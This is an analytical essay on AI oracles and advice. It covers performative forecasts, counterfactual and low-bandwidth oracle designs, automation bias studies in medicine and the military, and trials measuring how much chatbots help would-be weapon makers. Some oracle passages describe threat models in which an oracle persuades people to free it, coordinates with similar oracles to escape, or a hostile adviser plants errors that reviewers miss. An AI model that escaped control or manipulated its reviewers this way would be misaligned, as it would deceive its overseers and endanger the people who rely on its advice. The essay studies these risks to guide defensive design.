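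This could happen in two ways. A capable system might work out the effect of its forecast and choose the forecast accordingly. Or a company might run many forecasting models, keep the ones with the best scores, and so end up with an alarming one, even if no model took its own influence into account. Neither requires the system to remember anything. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for such incentives. The analyst draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects and removes any information that is useless for the decision. The system can gain from changing something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to its score. Here the chain runs from the forecast to the customers, then to the bank and then to the score, without passing through the system's memory.

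Some remedies change how people score forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that stops rewarding manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one if the forecast has limited influence. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

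Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run in which customers react gradually instead of all panicking at one threshold. Forecasting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would prove accurate in each case. But the best forecast under the logarithmic score is about 97%, which produces a real chance of about 94%. A system that gave this forecast would push the bank towards a run and also exaggerate the danger. In their simulations, which used a different score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. They add that accuracy would not be enough, because people would also want the system to choose an accurate forecast that leads to a good outcome over one that leads to a bad outcome.

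The danger depends on several conditions that often don't hold. Enough people must trust the system. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, for example, describes a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People must also have reason to act on the forecast, and deposit insurance gives bank customers less reason to panic. Most importantly, the published forecast must affect the score used to train or select the system. A language model that learns to predict old text can't improve its score by influencing events because, like Scientist AI, it learns from fixed data. The incentive appears when developers train or select models on how their published forecasts turned out, as they naturally might with a forecasting service.

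### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to score the system only when its forecast can't have influenced anybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. An operator asks a question that has a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody has seen yet.
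3. With some small probability, the software hides the answer permanently. An automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
4. In all other cases, the software shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.

If E stands for the event that the software hides the answer, the whole reward is

reward = (1 if E happens, otherwise 0) × accuracy score

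In the bank example, customers never see a hidden forecast, so the bank fails with probability 0.02 whatever the oracle wrote. Forecasting a 99% chance of failure would now receive an expected score of about −4.5, compared with −0.098 for the honest 2%. The same rule removes the reward for persuading people to release the oracle, because the oracle receives nothing when someone reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would escape if doing so increased its reward, so the design is not supposed to depend on the oracle's goodwill.

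The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 20, the oracle learns to predict 20, but publication raises the actual profit to 26. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

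The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the software hides one in 100, the oracle needs 50,000 questions to get 500 answers it can learn from. The operators have to go without those answers, and they can't ask a second oracle instead. The first might predict that people would read the second one's reply, and its forecast would then no longer describe a world without forecasts. The design also works only for questions that a machine can score later. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the software hides the answer, somebody still has to try the treatment before the answer can be scored.

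Bengio and colleagues propose a related precaution, which is to ask Scientist AI to predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They give elections as an example of events a forecast could sway. This method avoids having to wait for hidden answers, but it depends on the system representing the imagined world correctly. The answers also have the same drawback of describing a world that people aren't in.

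A commenter in *Oracle paper*, a discussion of the two designs that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, found a possible gap when many oracles think alike. Suppose a certain message would persuade its readers to set every oracle free. An oracle that shuts down before anyone reads the message gets no reward for sending it. But the oracle might reason that if it chooses to send the message, similar oracles have probably sent it already, so it could be freed just before it shuts down. This reasoning would be more plausible if the oracles had identical weights. It still requires a very strange and very capable system, so it matters less for current chatbots than the fact that they don't use this design.

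### Allowing only a few possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick its answer from a list that people have written in advance and consider safe. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. The restriction prevents it from writing a persuasive argument, a set of instructions or a plan with a hidden purpose. People do read this oracle's answers, and it gets a reward for them, so it can learn from every question.

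Such short answers give people very little information, and people have to think of the possible answers themselves. A five-bit answer can pick out one of 32 options. Someone with 1,024 options would need ten bits and might ask two oracles for five bits each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this unless the operators can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second, because two messages that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For the same reason, each reward must depend on only one answer. Otherwise, an oracle could spread a dangerous message over many sessions, as long as it could work out which part came next.

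Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent performative prediction, where a prediction affects its own outcome. Even a one-word answer can start a run on a bank. If the only permitted answers are "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive", and the first would prove correct 99% of the time and the second 98%, an oracle rewarded for being right would announce failure. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe questions like this as the worst ones to ask, because the oracle would be determining the result instead of describing it. A good question has the same best answer whether or not anyone hears it. But people have to recognise which kind of question they have before they ask it.

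One advantage of the low-bandwidth design for advice is that people can try the recommendation and judge it afterwards, whereas a counterfactual oracle needs a question whose answer a machine can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle which of several research projects to fund, then funding both its choice and another picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out than the random one, and the judges can use their own impressions to decide. Someone has to pay for the second project, and the judges could be wrong.

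This is closer to what people want from a planner than a forecast of next quarter's profits is, but people still do most of the planning. The manager who wanted shorter medicine rounds could ask a low-bandwidth oracle to choose among five timetables. She or her staff would first have to write all five, and would probably notice while writing them which drugs had to be given hours apart.

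## Do people catch harmful advice before they act on it?

A manager who has to write five timetables for an oracle to choose from does some thinking before getting advice. Most people who ask a chatbot for a plan see the advice first and then decide whether to follow it. All three views depend on how well people make that decision. The calculation with 1,000 plans assumed that a reviewer rejects 95% of the harmful ones.

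In most recent experiments, people catch wrong advice much less often than that. Researchers arrange for an AI system to give wrong advice and count how many people follow it. Many do. This problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation.

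### Physicians who received deliberate errors

The most direct test on doctors took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

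Physicians who got the unaltered AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got the altered set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the suggestions in the altered set contained errors, so the difference on those cases was probably about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that some physicians didn't get, rather than from harm done by the errors.

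*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. All 72 physicians had access to three sound and three flawed suggestions. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light showing how three models from different families rated each suggestion. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, which probably made them easier for other models to detect. Models that learned from similar text may share a genuine mistake, and the light would then be green for a flawed suggestion.

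### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

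In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

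The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many of them would have made the same mistake alone. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which is about 14 percentage points lower than without a chatbot. Having the chatbot also made people overconfident. They rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

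A 30-second time limit lowered people's scores without clearly changing how well they told good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither the rewards nor the feedback, but they still followed more than half.

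Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback by itself. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. For some participants, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, this chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time on the last question, compared with 67% for a chatbot that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% for the chatbot that had been wrong and 38% for the one that had been right.

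So people could not tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one by talking to it. They needed somebody to tell them the right answer. This is a serious problem when the advice is harmful, because people may only find out it was wrong when it injures them, or may die without finding out.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. In one of its experiments, 310 Americans were given six questions and could decline to answer any of them. People often ask an expert because they realize they don't know something. A man who takes warfarin and isn't sure which painkiller is safe may ask a pharmacist, but he has less reason to if a chatbot has already given him an answer.

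### Deciding before seeing the advice

People did better in studies where they had already committed to an answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their answers.

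| Study | Whose decisions count | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Everyone who consulted the chatbot | 20% |
| Shaw and Nave, with money and feedback | Everyone who consulted the chatbot | 42% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians who had first answered correctly | 65% |
| Berger and colleagues | People who had first answered correctly | 80% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Someone who has already found the right answer has a reason to reject a wrong one, whereas many of the people in Shaw and Nave's figures didn't know the right answer. It also matters whether people see the advice before forming their own judgement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to experienced doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Participants, even the physicians,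 deferred to the tool more when they saw its suggestion first.

Writing down an answer before opening the chat is therefore an easy precaution for experts, but it does little for someone with no answer to write down. In the Columbia experiment, fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady when the advice was bad. If those are percentage points, the explanations improve laypeople's accuracy on average when the tool is right more than 62% of the time. A company could truthfully report that its tool helps people, even though those people have almost no defence against its errors.

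Telling people to check the sources may not solve this. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study checked them and rated whether each source supported the answer. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed supported may simply have been more plausible. Overall, the physicians' accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

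Specialists who can examine the evidence directly seem to be safer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which software helped pathologists review lung samples. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But pathologists can check the sample themselves, while a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or stop a medicine usually has only the chatbot's account.

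Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person decide when they disagree. In their data, this was about 4.5 points more accurate than ordinary AI advice, but it was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of cases, whereas people who saw the advice themselves kept their own correct answer in 80%. The scheme was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and people who receive advice often reject it when it is correct. The arrangement with the best average results may therefore not offer the most protection against a dangerous answer.

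### Why review weakens as the system improves

When a system is rarely wrong, people have few chances to learn that it can make mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

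Weaker review doesn't always mean more harm, because

wrong answers that get through = share of answers that are wrong × share of those that the reviewer misses

If 10% of answers are wrong and the reviewer misses a fifth of them, 2% get through. If the system improves until only 1% are wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and misses four-fifths of them, 0.8% get through, so patients are better off. But she is now likely to miss any error that the improvement didn't remove, such as a rare and deadly one, or a plan with a hidden purpose.

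Relaxing may even be the sensible response. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, 1,000 such cases would divide up like this:

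| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 299 | 531 |
| AI wrong | 61 | 109 |

A physician who always insisted on her own diagnosis would rescue 61 patients from the AI's mistakes but impose her own mistakes on 531. If she never insisted, consulting her would change nothing. To do more good than harm, she would have to be nearly nine times as likely to insist in the 61 cases as in the 531. People are far worse than that at judging when to insist. In Berger and colleagues' data, people kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, a ratio of about 1.2.

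The cases in that comparison were exceptionally hard. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%, and the ratio a physician would need falls to about 4.5. The AI's and the physician's mistakes probably aren't independent, since the physician is likely to struggle with the same cases the AI gets wrong. That would make her even less useful as a check on the diagnosis.

A doctor can prevent harm without making the diagnosis herself. Even if she has no idea what is wrong with a patient, she may notice that the proposed drug would be fatal in combination with one the patient already takes. Microsoft's comparison doesn't measure this skill, which is probably the most important one for preventing deaths.

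Trials of doctors working with AI are consistent with the arithmetic. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. An earlier trial of treatment decisions had a similar result, and the doctors with AI also took longer than those without it. Such results give a hospital manager little reason to pay doctors to review the AI's answers, except to guard against errors that didn't occur in the trials.

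### Answers that people can check without trusting the source

All of this applies to reviewers who have to judge an answer by how convincing it seems, but some answers can be checked in other ways. Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude without trusting either of them, because a computer had checked every line. If the checker works, an answer that passes is safe to accept even from a dishonest system, and the reviewer remains just as useful as the system gets cleverer.

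People can only partly check medical advice before acting on it. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis of cancer before anyone operates, but nobody can know in advance how a particular patient will respond to the operation. Strategic advice is harder to check, because its quality depends on what an opponent does next. A government that follows advice on interest rates or prisons may wait years for the results, and even then it can't see what would have happened otherwise. Faults in such advice tend to appear only after people have acted on it, and people may never be able to trace the resulting harm to the advice.

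People also seem more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. That makes sense for a busy person, but it means that review is weakest for the answers whose errors nothing else will catch.

Armstrong advises preferring solutions that are checkable, reversible and specific. For the nursing home's medicine rounds, a plan that lists every drug with its new time is specific enough for a pharmacist to check each combination, whereas "simplify the evening round" leaves the dangerous details for later. The pharmacist's check works whether or not the chatbot is reliable. The home can also make the change reversible by trying it in one corridor for a week and keeping the old timetable ready. This limits the damage but doesn't undo it for a resident who breaks a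 hip during the trial. Some decisions, such as whether to answer a missile warning, can't be made reversible.

Designers can sometimes ask people to check only what they are competent to judge. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) considers a manager who asks a company database which shop sold the most of some product. If a language model writes the database query, an error can give her a wrong number that looks ordinary and that she can't audit. In Wu's design, the model interprets her question and restates it in plain words. She can confirm that this is what she meant to ask, even though she may not be able to read a database query. Conventional software then computes the answer without using a language model, and refuses any question it can't express exactly.

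With this method, the system answers far fewer questions. Wu accepts that the design cannot explore data or judge new problems, and planning consists largely of such judgements. The method could protect a nurse who asks for a recorded dose, but not a minister who asks what to do about a failing bank.

### How officers approve military targets

Military targeting shows what can happen to human review when an organisation is in a hurry. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. Lavender is not a chatbot, but its recommendations took effect as an oracle's answers would, through people who approved them and carried them out.

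The officers said that a check of several hundred names found Lavender correct about 90% of the time, and that the army then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, the list would have contained about 3,700 mistakes, and checking each target's sex would have caught few of them.

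The army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the army's rules. The interviews were anonymous, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. If the officers were right, automation bias was only part of the problem, because their commanders had decided how much checking to require, and officers who wanted to check more carefully would have had to fall behind the pace the army had set.

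### Practising with advisers that are trained to make the player lose

In most of these experiments, producing the wrong advice took no more skill than the people receiving it had. A capable system with bad aims would choose errors that its particular user was likely to miss. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) suggest studying this kind of advice with chess, where computers are already far better than any human.

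Each player would be randomly assigned one AI adviser, trained either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind, and the researchers would set those odds so that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. The player would choose a move before seeing any advice, then keep it or switch to one the adviser suggested, so the researchers could see when the advice changed a decision.

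A hostile adviser that suggested obvious blunders would be caught, so it would have to find moves that look strong but fail several turns later. A friendly adviser would also struggle to earn trust, because the best move can look bizarre to a human and a hostile adviser can copy any reassurance a friendly one offers. Miller and colleagues wanted to know what probability of being friendly makes an adviser worth listening to. Oracles would look less promising if that threshold were 40% for a well-trained player than if it were 20%.

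No published experiment appears to have carried out the full design. Members of the forum LessWrong played some informal games of "Deception Chess" in 2023, but people acted as both the honest and the lying advisers. Jones and colleagues' experiment, like the proposal, assigned people a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot without telling them which, but its participants didn't know the odds and its chatbots weren't superhuman at the task. Miller and colleagues point out that chess gives no practice against a system that can manipulate people into acting against their own interests, and they worry that developers who outwit a chess adviser may become overconfident.

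They also describe a simpler game that shows when an adviser's good record is a reason to trust it. A player opens two of many doors in turn, and the adviser suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser suggests the door with the great prize first. A hostile adviser never would, because it could do nothing afterwards to make up for giving that prize away. A player who finds the great prize behind the first door can therefore safely follow the second suggestion.

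Suppose there is now a trap behind one door. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and the player then loses far more than the great prize is worth. A hostile adviser will give away the prize if that persuades the player to open the trapped door next, so a friendly adviser can no longer prove that it is friendly. Good advice on small matters is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile adviser would lose more by giving it than it could later gain from the player's trust.

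## How much does AI advice add to what a malicious person can do?

When the user intends harm, the danger comes from good advice, and the people who need protection take no part in the conversation. This user also supplies most of what a restricted system lacks. He brings a harmful goal, keeps his own notes between sessions, and carries out the steps himself. He may even benefit from the system's lack of memory, since the system can't connect a harmless-looking question on Monday with another on Tuesday.

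The danger depends mostly on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than without it. A chatbot's answer may be frightening but provide almost no uplift if it only repeats a page from a library book.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps by randomly assigning ordinary volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Both groups get the internet because a real attacker without AI would still have search engines, textbooks and videos. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and persistence on average. Comparing real attackers who used chatbots with those who didn't would be misleading, because the more determined ones might be more likely both to use a chatbot and to succeed.

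Both groups then attempt a task that stands in for the dangerous one. It calls for similar skills, but success produces nothing harmful. Ideally, the people who grade the results don't know who had AI. The gap between the groups is often given as a ratio:

risk ratio = share who succeed with AI / share who succeed without it

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate. Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the results. If only a few people succeed, the range is wide, because one or two lucky volunteers can change the ratio a lot.

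### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let 153 people with very little laboratory experience use a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The volunteers, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

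The organisers told the volunteers what to achieve, but the volunteers had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots before the random assignment. Then 77 people got the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 got the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

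The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

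The difference in the first row is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a rate more than two and a half times that without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

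The result for cell growth narrowly missed the usual standard for significance among all volunteers (P = 0.059) but met it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The second comparison excludes people who dropped out, and it was one of several the researchers made. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind with AI. The estimate ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices modest help, and they make a very large effect unlikely.

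### Trials that end with a written answer

AI looks far more helpful when the task is to answer questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial used models of about the same generation, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with progress in AI.

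The trial was small. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it, and 47 with a scientific background typically did one task each. A few participants also found some of the questions online. Experts had done four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist.

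The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that people could learn to get more from them. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) assessed seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial in which people write an entire plan. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Based on this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, according to the model's *System card* (2025), which describes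 its abilities and risks.

In early 2026, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to write catastrophic scenarios with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings. In a trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists used a later model, Mythos 5, and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly, but with three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference.

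### Why help on paper may not reach the laboratory

The difference between making success 1.4 times and four times as likely matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 untrained people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. On average, one attack would succeed every ten years. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, one would succeed about every seven years, and if it made success four times as likely, one would succeed every two and a half years. The number of attempts matters just as much, but uplift trials can't measure whether chatbots encourage more people to try, because the organisers tell every participant to try.

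A large gain in planning can lead to only a small gain in finished projects if the people who gain most then fail at something else. Suppose 25 of 100 novices can work out a sound plan from the internet, and AI lets all 100 do so, a fourfold improvement. If only five of the 100 have the practical skill to carry out the plan, and four of those five were among the original 25, the number who finish rises from four to five.

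Hong and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since people with AI got further than those without it but didn't finish more often. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and practising, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy or keeping samples free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and the AI group became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping.

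The models also often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but those requests were correct about as often. Participants in a written trial may get marks for the correct parts of a flawed plan, but in a laboratory a single mistake can ruin weeks of work.

People often fail to catch bad advice, which gives some protection against malicious users. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that test users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. An uncaught error can injure a patient who trusts a chatbot, but it can also ruin a novice's attempt to make a weapon. This protects much less against trained scientists, who can ask better questions and recognise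 a wrong answer.

The laboratory trial may have made the dangerous task look too easy or too hard. Its organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without raising suspicion. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But 40% of the people with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and practise getting better answers. Most importantly, the models used in the trial are now more than a year old.

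### How far newer models have moved

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how strictly to guard a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them to catastrophic effect. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team working on new types of weapon could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

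Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. The company takes this view of the lower threshold partly as a precaution. It wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold. Even so, this is a large change from mid-2025, when the laboratory volunteers were using Claude Opus 4.

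Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence against this conclusion came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

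When five teams did the same exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With so few teams, chance could easily change the order. Still, both exercises suggest that a trained biologist with a strong model can write a plan close to a specialist's in a field outside their own. Neither exercise included a team without AI, so they are better evidence of the plans' quality than of exactly how much the AI helped.

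The same models performed worse at inventing weapons. Anthropic asked staff members with scientific training to use Mythos 5.1 to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, and their plans were only marginally feasible. Reviewers found guesses presented as figures, errors of scale, and assurances that practical obstacles wouldn't matter, which the model withdrew when challenged. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

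A model below the higher threshold can still give a lot of help. In April 2026, the threshold was still "significant help" towards weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that many models already gave significant help in the literal sense, by making people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. The later definition requires a model to replace scarce experts, which is close to the standard the company had already been applying. But a model can greatly speed up those experts without replacing them. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably do so for well-resourced teams developing new biological weapons, and materially improve their chances of success.

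In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's latest results. Graders estimated that teams' reports written with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, also notes how heavily Anthropic depends on exercises with people. Such exercises are slow to run and usually small, so they could miss a change that matters.

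These results describe what the models can do at their most helpful, often with safeguards removed, but the public gets a more restricted product. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. For a malicious user of a stateless chatbot, these safeguards are a bigger obstacle than the lack of memory. They are less of an obstacle to governments. Anthropic thought a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities, for example by stealing its weights.

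### How easily people get dangerous answers

In a test of less specialised knowledge, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist activity, and 32% of the requests produced information that it considered usable, according to DW. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (2026) describes how federal investigators posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. These tests show that safeguards can fail, but they don't show how much the AI advice added, because nobody measured what the same investigators could have planned with a search engine.

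The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. The laboratory trial showed that someone who can follow a guide may still be unable to complete the work, and the reporting contains no evidence that anyone built a weapon. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities.

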